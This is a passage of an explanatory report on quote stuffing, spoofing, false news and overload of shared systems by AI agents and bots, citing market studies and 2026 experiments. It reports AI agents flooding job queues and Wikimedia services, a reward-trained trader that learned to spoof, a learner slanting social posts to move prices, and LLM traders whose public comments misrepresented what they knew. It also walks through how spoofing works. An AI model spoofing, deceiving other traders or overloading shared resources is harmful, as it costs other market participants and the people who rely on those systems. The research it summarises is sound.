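The busiest minute in their data came on 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House. Nasdaq's feed carried more than 8.2 million messages in that minute. Traders were reacting to the report, and most of them presumably were not trying to slow anyone down. A check for Reuters stories about individual companies would not necessarily exclude such a minute, and Gao and Mizrach use that day to illustrate how volume typically rises during quote stuffing. The link between cancellations and high-frequency trading was also far stronger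 in 2013 than in any other year, and the hoax may be part of the reason.

The effects on other exchanges are hard to interpret too. The bursts in the study were on Nasdaq, but volatility rose by about the same factor on Arca and Amex. If the harm came from congestion in Nasdaq's systems, one would expect volatility to rise most on Nasdaq. The sender might have flooded several exchanges at once, or the same trading programs might have withdrawn from all of them. A common cause, such as a large sale, would also produce this pattern.

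#### Delays in the consolidated feed

Gao and Mizrach tested the mechanism more directly by measuring how far the SIP lagged behind the exchanges, using timestamps that became available in August 2015. For each stock and day with a burst, they estimated how each minute's delay depended on total Nasdaq message traffic and on high-frequency messages about that stock during the burst.

Total traffic had a statistically significant effect on the feed's delay in more than 95% of cases. The burst itself had a significant effect in only 15% of cases in 2015 and 11–14% in 2016, though the proportion was 26–33% where a stock had repeated bursts on the same day. Chance alone would normally produce 5% or less, but in most cases there was no significant evidence that the burst had delayed the feed.

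This doesn't show that most bursts were harmless. On a day with a single burst, the estimate depends on one minute out of 380, so a real delay could easily go undetected. A burst might also slow rival firms' own computers without affecting the consolidated feed.

The positive results are also open to doubt. Gao and Mizrach report that it takes about 80,000 ordinary messages to slow the SIP by a millisecond, compared with only 268 cancellations in the affected stock. But they define the delay as the longest one for that stock within the minute. The longest delay tends to rise with the number of quotes, so a burst that produces many more quotes is likely to raise it even if the feed is working exactly as before. The average delay during a burst would be a better measure.

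#### Innocent reasons to cancel

Besides withdrawing outdated offers to avoid being sniped, market makers cancel orders to adjust to their own trades. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) gives the example of a firm with one order to buy a stock and one to sell it. When someone accepts the sell order, the firm may want to raise both its prices, so it cancels and replaces the buy order, and has then cancelled half its orders. Citadel Securities has an obvious interest in the argument, since it trades this way itself, but the arithmetic is sound, and the rate is higher for a firm that trades on several exchanges. A firm with the same two orders on each of ten exchanges would have to cancel 19 of its 20 orders after one trade, or 95%.

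*Fleeting Orders* (Baruch and Glosten, 2013) offers another innocent explanation. In its model, traders replace their orders quickly because an offer that stays at a known price invites a rival to undercut it slightly and take the trade, and the outcome is benign. Gao and Mizrach object that the model assumes only traders who post offers for others to accept use short-lived orders, when aggressive traders might use them too. The model also seems better at explaining why traders cancel so many orders every day than why a quiet stock suddenly has thousands of cancellations in one minute.

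Egginton and colleagues suggest that two algorithms may keep reacting to each other, an explanation that fits sudden bursts better. Suppose two programs each try to sell a stock for one cent less than the other. They lower their prices until one reaches its limit and raises its price, then they start again. At one new order every two milliseconds, they would send 30,000 orders in a minute. Neither program's owner would be trying to slow the market, but every other reader of the feed would have to process the same messages as in a deliberate attack.

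The studies provide fairly good evidence that bursts occurred often around 2010 and that trading conditions were worse during them. The evidence that bursts made conditions worse is weaker, and the evidence that someone usually sent them on purpose is weaker still. A stronger test would combine the studies' designs by checking whether a burst in one stock widens spreads in unrelated stocks on the same Nasdaq channel but not in stocks on the other five channels. A company's own news could not easily produce that result.

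### The flash crash of 2010

Much of the public interest in quote stuffing began with the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The following month, Nanex published an analysis arguing that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had waited in a queue and received time stamps only on leaving it, so old prices looked current. As the market fell, the exchange's outdated bids appeared to be the best available, and brokers' systems sent sell orders there. Nanex also found extreme bursts of quotes that day and suspected that traders were sending them deliberately to slow their competitors.

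The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, reached a different conclusion in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced the start of the crash to a large investor's automated program, which sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Buyers became scarce, and the fall spread to individual stocks as many firms stopped trading. Some orders then traded at prices as low as a cent because no serious offers remained.

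The regulators considered quote stuffing and accepted that the consolidated feeds had been slow, which would have affected firms that used them to make trading decisions or check their data. They also interviewed many of the firms that had withdrawn, which gave a variety of reasons for doing so. But they concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that delays had triggered the crash or caused the extreme price movements.

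This seems the better-supported account of what started the crash, because the regulators had access to firms' records and staff, while Nanex had to infer motives from patterns in public data. A falling market also naturally produces huge numbers of messages, so bursts and delays would have occurred even if nobody was stuffing quotes. But the regulators' conclusion leaves open whether some traders stuffed quotes that day, and whether delays made the crash worse once it had begun. Gao and Mizrach cite that day as one of the occasions when the consolidated feed, normally a millisecond or two behind, lagged by much more.

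The regulators' account also describes a different kind of failure, in which a shared signal, trading volume, became misleading without anyone needing to cancel orders or deceive others. The investor's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-frequency firms passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The program treated this activity as demand and sold faster.

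In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing that they said had contributed to the 2010 flash crash. The charge concerned false signals and doesn't support the claim about quote stuffing.

### Evidence since 2016

Gao and Mizrach's counts end in 2016. The SEC has published figures on cancellations both before and since, and they show how much ordinary trading now resembles activity once considered suspicious.

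A high cancellation rate can't by itself be a sign of quote stuffing, because the rate is now high in almost every stock. According to *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*, traders cancelled about 9% of orders in 1994–1995 and more than 94% in 2018, when about half of quotes lasted less than half a second. The SEC's *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement* found in late 2013 that cancellations made up 95.6% of all the events that ended or reduced an order, and trades made up the other 4.4%.

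The ratio of cancellations to trades can rise while the number of bursts falls. Gao and Mizrach found that this ratio tripled on Nasdaq, from 28 in 2008 to 84 in 2013, although there were far fewer bursts in 2013 than in 2008.

Cancellation rates also vary with an order's distance from the best price. The SEC staff found 4.6 cancellations per trade for orders that improved on the best price, 9.8 for orders at the best price, and 117 for orders more than half a per cent away from it. These distant orders rarely trade, but they add to the work of anyone who reads a direct feed. Traders cancelled them more slowly, with about 55% of full cancellations at the best price coming within half a second, compared with 20% for the most distant orders. This pattern looks more like risk management than stuffing, because an outdated order at the best price is the one most likely to lose money, while a firm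 that only wanted to create traffic would have reason to keep its orders where nobody would accept them. However, these figures describe typical behaviour, and a small number of deliberate bursts would hardly change them.

Traders also cancel orders faster than they did in 2013. The SEC's *The Speed of the Equity Markets* (2013) reports that in the second quarter of that year, fewer than 8% of cancellations came within half a millisecond of the order and a quarter came within 50 milliseconds. In the last quarter of 2025, the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* data for large companies show 11% of cancellations within a tenth of a millisecond and 27% within one millisecond. The comparison is rough because the 2013 figures cover companies of all sizes, but SEC data for both mid-sized and small companies also indicate faster cancellation than in 2013.

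In 2013 the SEC's staff argued that the speed of cancellation was not alarming, because other traders accepted orders about as quickly as their owners cancelled them. Half a second or less after an order was placed, 38.7% of all cancellations had occurred, and 27.2% of all trades involved an order that had been in the book for half a second or less. The table makes a similar comparison for 2025, and each cell gives the share of cancellations followed by the share of trades.

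| Companies | Within 1 millisecond | Within 100 milliseconds | Within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (October–December 2025) | 27% / 21% | 57% / 36% | 76% / 53% |
| Mid-sized (January–March 2025) | 18% / 13% | 35% / 19% | 49% / 23% |
| Small (July–September 2025) | 14% / 15% | 37% / 27% | 49% / 39% |

The argument still holds fairly well for small companies but is less convincing for mid-sized ones, where about half of cancellations but less than a quarter of trades happen within a second. However, fast traders can accept many of these orders before they disappear. A person watching a screen is too slow to accept most of them and has to rely on a broker's software.

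None of this shows how common bursts are today. The SEC's *Summary Metrics by Decile and Quartile* (2026) extends the official series on cancellations and trades to September 2026, but it groups stocks by features such as size and price, and averages hide short events. If a stock has a million cancellations in a quarter, a burst of 10,000 in one minute adds 1% to the total, although it might make the order book useless to slower readers for that minute. To find out whether quote stuffing has continued to decline, someone would have to repeat the minute-by-minute count on current data, preferably with records that identify the senders.

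## Overload by AI agents outside financial markets

Researchers running an experiment choose which agents send messages and write their instructions, whereas stock-market records rarely show who sent a burst of messages or why. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran on its own models, in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that asked the system to take their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests.

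AI agents can overload a shared system without any of them trying to harm the others. Suppose a system gives each free slot to the next request that arrives. If nine agents each send one request a second and a tenth sends 30, the tenth gets 30 of every 39 slots. Once the others copy it, each agent is back to one slot in ten, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second instead of the 10 that would have given every agent the same share. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *competitive resource overreach*, where agents' individually rational demands add up to more than the system can handle, even though a workable division exists.

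Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood, so the run is better evidence of wasted requests than of lost work.

### Why similar agents crowd together

When people get no reply, some might try again the next day, some might telephone someone and others might give up. Anthropic found much less variety among agents that shared a model, similar software and similar information. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they have different backgrounds and come from different companies, but still less than people do.

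Agents' tendency to make the same choice does little harm when it produces duplicate names, but it wastes capacity when they share limited resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one version, agents running an OpenAI model could read a report of the previous round's traffic. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. Each group completed 14 jobs in three rounds, although two rounds at full capacity would have completed all 16. Groups without the traffic report finished their jobs sooner, because the rejected agents mostly tried A again.

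The report was accurate, but every agent drew the same conclusion from it. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With two of the models, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared one number. The overall share of requests to each server barely changed, so the gain came from agents no longer choosing the same server at the same time.

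*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that a mix of models makes overload worse when resources are scarce. In its experiment, seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. When it had room for fewer than half, the mixed groups overloaded it more often than a baseline of identical agents. However, the baseline agents were independent coin tosses, weighted so that average demand equalled capacity, and few real agents could set their demand so precisely. In Johnson's calculations, identical agents that learned from their results did worst of all.

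Johnson explains that demand varies most when agents move in large blocks. Seven agents that always act together contribute 7² = 49 to the variance of demand, while the same seven split into blocks of three, three and one contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A mix of models should reduce the variance if it breaks up the blocks, but different models may still respond to a shared report in the same way.

### How delay grows near capacity

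Delays become serious before demand exceeds capacity. Suppose a reviewer handles 10 reports a day on average and λ reports arrive each day. In the standard model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the mean delay between a report's arrival and its completion is

W = 1/(10 − λ) days

When the number of reports rises 19%, from 8 a day to 9.5, the delay quadruples from half a day to two days. Above 10 a day, the backlog keeps growing. At 12 a day, about 60 reports are waiting after a month, and a new one waits six days.

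The formula assumes that senders act independently. Agents that respond to the same event at the same moment send their reports in bunches, which lengthens delays. If 45 reports arrive at once, this reviewer needs four and a half days to clear them, even if nothing else comes in.

The formula applies whether or not the reports are true, but their accuracy affects the reviewer's options. If five of 12 daily reports are false and software can reject them instantly, the mean delay for the other seven is eight hours. If all 12 are accurate, the reviewer needs more help or has to leave some real problems waiting.

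### Bug reports and code submissions

The best-documented real case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Researchers report security flaws to a small team of people, who check the reports, fix the real flaws and publish advisories. Automated systems depend on the team's decisions. Vulnerability scanners compare installed software with the published flaws, and any program that includes curl relies on the fixes.

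Curl paid rewards for reports of real flaws, and its trouble began when language models made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* describes seven submissions in 16 hours in January 2026. The team tried several rules to discourage AI-written reports, but according to the Linux news site LWN, the volume was still too great, and curl stopped paying for reports. Even false reports that deceived nobody took up the team's time, because someone had to check each one.

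The reports soon improved, but their number kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that false AI reports were no longer a problem. The team was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many others described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

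By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The queueing formula may explain why this change felt sudden. Suppose the team could handle 1.25 reports a day, an invented figure, and received 0.25 a day in 2024, 0.55 in 2025 and 1.1 in 2026. The mean delay would rise from 1 day to 1.4 days, and then to almost 7.

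By October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) reported 22 fixes waiting for the next release. The team had also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, which suggests how much of a burden the reports had been. Within days, the maintainers felt relieved and returned to reviewing new features and working on neglected code. Stenberg knew of no emergency in July, though it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything.

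In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in open-source software, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Curl had asked to join the service. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, and 11 of those were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Many of the flaws were unlikely ever to affect a user, but the curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because another body can enter them in the public catalogue of known flaws if curl refuses to.

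These reports also have benefits. A researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team recognised how serious it was and brought the October release forward. The report could easily have been stuck behind dozens of trivial ones.

The burden on the maintainers is therefore well documented, but harm to the systems that depend on curl is mostly inferred. Such harm could come from public disclosure of vulnerabilities before they are fixed. Since late October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so more people can share the work. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them before users receive a fix.

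Code submissions can pile up in the same way. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code that someone has to review and merge. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists pull requests among 50 kinds of submission that now take almost no effort to produce because of AI. Writing a pull request used to take enough effort to limit the number that reviewers received.

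In one 12-hour run of Anthropic's experiments, 80 agents using Opus 4.6 quickly built up a backlog, opening 980 pull requests, or one every 44 seconds, and closing few of them. The share that agents merged fell steeply as the group grew from 10 to 80. Conflicts contributed as well as volume, because agents abandoned many changes that clashed with one another. Newer models merged most of their pull requests, though some did so largely by avoiding one another's files. The dependent systems here were the other agents building on the shared code, and Anthropic observed the backlog directly.

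### Crawlers on public sites

Readers can also overload a channel, because every request uses some of a server's capacity. Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller). *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) notes that demand has grown especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

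Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres, which can handle most human readers' requests. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures describe the same set of requests, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

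Search engines, language models and many other programs read Wikimedia's sites. The extra cost to Wikimedia has been measured, but Petrillo and Müller give no figures for slower or missing responses to those programs. They describe constant disruption for the staff who maintain the servers. Crawlers also visit the bug tracker and code review site, adding to the load on the tools that staff use for repairs. Because bots are hard to tell apart, measures against the worst ones can also block well-behaved programs.

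Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects, including the code-hosting site SourceHut, were struggling with aggressive crawlers. The load has probably grown since. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) cites data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits from AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year.

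In October 2026, Wikimedia complained that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests for data and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets programs search a large database of facts. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the foundation thought this activity might have been one cause of a partial outage of the service in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) is less cautious and counts the interruption as part of the agents' activity. The outage would have affected any program that relied on the service, but the agents' role in it is an inference.

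### Bots that fill blockchains

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers copy and check. Wallets, exchanges and analysis services read it to find out who owns what and what prices people are trading at. The network adds transactions in blocks, and each block can hold only a limited amount of computation, measured in units called *gas*. Base and Optimism are *rollups*, networks that process transactions cheaply and record the results on the larger Ethereum blockchain.

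Arbitrage bots profit when the same asset has different prices on two exchanges. On Base, a bot can't see other people's transactions until the network has published them, and by then a competitor has usually taken the opportunity. So the bot sends transactions without knowing whether an opportunity exists. Each one checks prices while it runs and trades only if it finds a profit. Most find none but still use gas. These bots are simpler than AI agents, but they respond to cheap access much as the agents in Anthropic's job queue do.

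Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examined a bot that failed about 350 times for each success. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) One successful trade earned 12 cents. To break even on trades of that size, the bot could spend no more than about 0.03 cents on each failure. It used around 132 million gas per success, while a simple trade of this kind can use as little as 200,000. Other bots may be less wasteful, since *To Wait or To Probe* found that bots differ in how efficiently they search.

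Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base expanded its capacity from 15 million to about 26 million gas a second. Flashbots found that gas use excluding the bots' failed searches stayed at roughly 12 million a second, so almost all the new capacity went to those searches, and their share rose from 20% to about 54%. In a sample of a million blocks from February, the searches accounted for 56% of the gas but only 14% of the fees.

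Flashbots was promoting its own auction system as the remedy, so other measurements matter. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* found that arbitrage of this kind, including successful trades, used 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only about 7% on another rollup, Arbitrum. In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) estimated that the bots took about half of the capacity Base had added through early 2025, rather than nearly all of it. In their model, the bots' share levels off as a network grows. Flashbots' claim that such bots are the main limit on growth therefore looks too strong, though both analyses find that the bots use much of the capacity.

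The public ledger records how much gas the bots used, but their effect on other users is harder to establish. Flashbots argues that the bots raise fees, which seems likely, but nobody can observe what fees would have been without them. The evidence of harm to automated readers is more direct. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan, a service that makes blockchain records searchable, and several similar services announced an end to free automated access to Base's data, which the services blamed on the cost of processing so many transactions. They may also have had commercial reasons to start charging, but either way, programs that relied on the free access would have to pay or find another source.

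## False signals in market prices and news

A spoofer can use a single order to mislead every program that reads the order book. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in futures markets, and in September 2020 US authorities fined JPMorgan $920 million for spoofing metals and US Treasury futures.

### How spoofing works

*Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the best buy order for a stock is at $99 and the best sell order is at $100. The table adds invented share quantities.

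| Orders in the book | At the start | The false order arrives | Other programs react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at $100.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Sell at $99.90 | – | 2,000 (false) | 2,000 (false) |
| Buy at $99.00 | 300 | 300 | – |
| Buy at $98.75 | 100 (spoofer's) | 100 (spoofer's) | 100 (spoofer's) |

The spoofer has a genuine order to buy 100 shares at $98.75. No seller accepts it, because another buyer is offering to pay $99.00. The spoofer then offers to sell 2,000 shares at $99.90. Many programs predict short-term price moves by comparing how many shares traders want to buy and sell at the best prices. The two sides were equal before, but now there are almost seven times as many shares for sale as traders want to buy. The programs predict a fall, and the one that offered to pay $99.00 cancels its order. The best price a seller can get is now $98.75, and a seller accepts it. The spoofer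 immediately cancels the false sell order.

The spoofer has saved 25 cents a share at the seller's expense. The spoofer risks someone buying the 2,000 shares first, because the spoofer may not own them. To sell at a higher price, a spoofer places a large false buy order instead.

A program could protect itself by ignoring large orders, but it would then lose the information that genuine large orders carry about where the price is going.

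### Evidence from Canadian stocks

Economists disagree about whether manipulation harms a market overall. Brogaard and colleagues set out to test a 2021 model by Williams and Skrzypacz, which predicts that spoofing raises the cost of trading and makes prices more volatile and slower to reflect new information. But in a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea, manipulators make prices more accurate, because their trades look like mistakes and so give others a reason to gather information and profit from it.

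Brogaard and colleagues had records of 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. The records identify each trader by a code, which the quote-stuffing studies lacked. An order counted as spoofing if it met six conditions:

- The trader cancelled it.
- It improved on the best price in the book.
- It came within a second after the same trader's order on the opposite side.
- It was larger than that opposite order.
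- The trader cancelled it within a second after the opposite order traded or disappeared.
- The trader made no trade in the same direction as the suspect order during that second.

A spoofing attempt succeeded if the opposite order traded. Stocks averaged 128 attempts a day, of which about 5 succeeded. The median was four attempts and no successes, so a small number of stocks and days account for most of the spoofing.

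Spoofers choose where and when to spoof, so finding more spoofing in volatile stocks wouldn't show that spoofing causes volatility. Brogaard and colleagues therefore used 12 SEC announcements about market manipulation cases as an outside influence on the amount of spoofing. Nearly half the companies also had shares listed in the United States, where SEC rules apply. In the five days after an announcement, successful spoofing in those stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations compared with stocks listed only in Canada. They used the accompanying changes in the market to estimate the effect of one standard deviation more spoofing, or about 13 more successful orders a day.

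| Measure | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility over one minute | +12% | Yes |
| Volatility over five minutes | +8% | No |
| Displayed spread between best prices | +8% | No |
| Effective spread, which reflects the prices traders actually got | +65% | Yes |
| Pricing error, the size of temporary departures from an estimated efficient price | +26% | Yes |

The estimates are logarithmic, so the 65% is closer to 92%. A second measure of price efficiency also got worse, but the evidence for this was weak. The difference between the displayed and effective spreads makes sense, because a false order that improves on the best price makes trading look cheaper than it is.

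The direction of these effects is fairly convincing. Market makers also cancel many orders, but Brogaard and colleagues found that market making was associated with lower volatility and narrower spreads, so the six conditions probably weren't just detecting market makers.

The size of the effects is harder to believe. A fall of 0.19 standard deviations is only about 2.4 successful orders a day, yet the estimates imply that it narrowed effective spreads by about 12%. Successful spoofing orders made up just 0.002% of order volume on average. Failed attempts, which were far more common and also mislead readers, could explain part of the effect. The announcements may also have discouraged other kinds of manipulation. One concerned four people whom the SEC accused of inflating the share prices of two tiny companies, which is not spoofing. If such schemes also became rarer, the estimates wrongly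 attribute some of their harm to spoofing.

### Trading programs that learn to spoof

The traders in the Canadian data presumably acted deliberately, but a program that learns from its profits could arrive at the same behaviour without anyone intending it. To find out what encourages traders to manipulate prices, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, had already modelled spoofing as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards.

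In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a trader trained only to maximise profit would discover spoofing. The simulated market had 1,000 traders that compared the price with their own estimate of the stock's value. Another ten predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. The learning trader could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the market price, cancel or renew its orders, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its profit in dollars, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. After it had trained for ten simulated days, Byrd measured its results over ten more.

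To judge whether it was spoofing, Byrd used a detector that was trained on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program and gives a score from 0 to 1. The profits in the table are daily averages, and the last column excludes the book reader closest to the exchange.

| Trader under test | Detector score | Its profit | Profit of each other book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that can't place or cancel waiting orders | 0.00 | $405 | −$1,776 |
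| Program with fixed spoofing rules | 0.84 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all the actions | 0.76 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |

The learner with all the actions had learned to buy shares, place false buy orders that were not meant to be accepted, and sell after traders that read the order book had pushed up the price. With somewhat smaller false orders, it made about $121,000 a day. It occasionally had catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted the false orders.

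The traders that read the order book lost far more than the spoofer gained. The averages imply that these ten traders together lost about $7 million a day, of which the spoofer got less than 1%. Because profits and losses in this market sum to roughly zero, the rest went to the thousand traders that never looked at the book.

Byrd suggests that those traders gained because the book readers had been exploiting them and no longer could. That explanation doesn't fit the table very well, because the slower book readers were already losing money on average when nobody was spoofing.

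#### What the result depended on

The strategy depended mainly on other traders reading the order book and acting on it. The evidence for this is which traders lost money, since Byrd never ran the market without the ten book readers, but it is hard to see how the strategy could work if nobody looked at the orders. The strategy also depended on the size of the false orders, because the book readers reacted less to smaller ones.

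The learner also needed to be able to place and cancel orders, a condition that *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) names in its short review of learned spoofing. The restricted learner in the table could do neither, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a trader could place waiting orders but not cancel them.

Other conditions also favoured spoofing. The learner faced no fines and could reach the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while the book readers took between 21 and 399 millionths. Byrd had also checked that a fixed spoofing strategy made money with much the same list of actions, so the learner only had to find a good sequence among a handful of moves, which is much easier than inventing market manipulation from nothing. Still, nothing in its reward favoured spoofing over honest trading, which was also profitable but earned far less.

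Byrd also trained versions using the detector to steer them away from spoofing, and they still made around $20,000 a day. Under US guidance, merely reckless trading is not spoofing, so a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might not have broken the ban on spoofing.

### Misleading posts and messages

Language models give trading programs more ways to mislead people than orders alone. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulation in which a trading agent that learns also wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and what mood to express, on a scale from −1 to 1. A small language model turned the mood into a post about the stock. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, most of them from other simulated authors, and bought or sold according to their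 overall tone. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days.

The learner's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its actions meant. When it could post, its average daily profit rose 50%, from $533 to $803, and it made more money in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that it had learned to slant its posts to make the other trader move prices in its favour.

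This is weaker evidence than the spoofing experiment. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, while the learner gained $270. Most of the gain must have come from the replayed orders, which can't respond to anything. The other trader's small purchases and sales may have moved prices enough to help, but this looks unlikely from the numbers. Results also varied a lot from run to run. If the runs were independent, the $270 gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both tests used the same five days. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of data that the learner had trained on.

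*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studied language models that trade directly. In groups of three, each model received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then bought and sold a contract that paid out if the answer was yes. In some markets, the models could also post public comments, which Galanis compared with the private notes they wrote for use in later rounds. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average much shorter than the notes and differed from them in content. Some comments misrepresented what the trader knew, and this became more common when the models received a summary of how earlier markets had gone.

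The comments did not significantly affect the accuracy of prices. Economic theory predicts this for the contracts that Galanis used, since rational traders can work out the answer from one another's trades. The damage from a misleading message therefore depends on whether readers rely on it for information, as the second trader in Byrd's market did with posts, its only source.

### The Associated Press tweet

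On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US stocks lost $136 billion within minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Prices recovered soon after people learned that the report was false.

The $136 billion measures how far prices fell, not what investors lost. Someone who held their shares throughout lost nothing, but anyone who sold during the fall got too little for them. Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, though people who saw the tweet could have sold too. The false signal may also have spread from the news feed to the order book. Many programs sell or withdraw their offers to buy when prices fall suddenly, so some of the programs that sold may never have read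 the tweet.

False news moved prices before social media existed. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost it $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena showed these hoaxes to three language models from 2026. Each model managed 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna (an OpenAI model) |
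|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, with "the President" in place of Obama's name | 99% | 96% | Almost never |
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 100% | 100% | 77% |

When Luna held its shares after the tweet, it usually replied that the report needed confirmation, but it did not say this about the press release.

Gemini did much better with the tweet's original wording, selling in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. But changing one name made it sell almost every time. It seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim, which wouldn't help with a new hoax.

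#### From one sale to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single $100 stock, with agents that made the same choices the models had made. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Without agents, a false report of an SEC investigation hardly moved the price. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 400 agents of any of the three models, it did so in every run. The price recovered within minutes, as prices did in 2013.

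Much of the price drop came from the timing of the sales. The 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares within four minutes, each in one order, and the price fell by almost 10%. When a different program sold the same number of shares steadily over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%.

In this case, the agents were misled, and their sales then misled programs that read prices, though the agents didn't lie to anyone. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that agents with the same feed and similar rules can push up a stock's trading volume and move its price in one direction without any spoofing. Its test leaves out the effect of the agents' trades on prices, though, so it can't show how many agents this would take.

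### When every trader reads the same commentary

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) simulates a market in which misleading commentary never stops, whereas a hoax usually lasts a few minutes.

Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a stock that was worth $100 at first, $120 after a third of the simulation and $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models, which saw the current price and an estimate of the stock's value. The others bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the models' share of the market from zero to 100%, using one model at a time (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash).

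In every round, all the models read the same eight pieces of commentary. The neutral version mixed ordinary positive and negative remarks. In the slanted version, all eight pieces said the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one.

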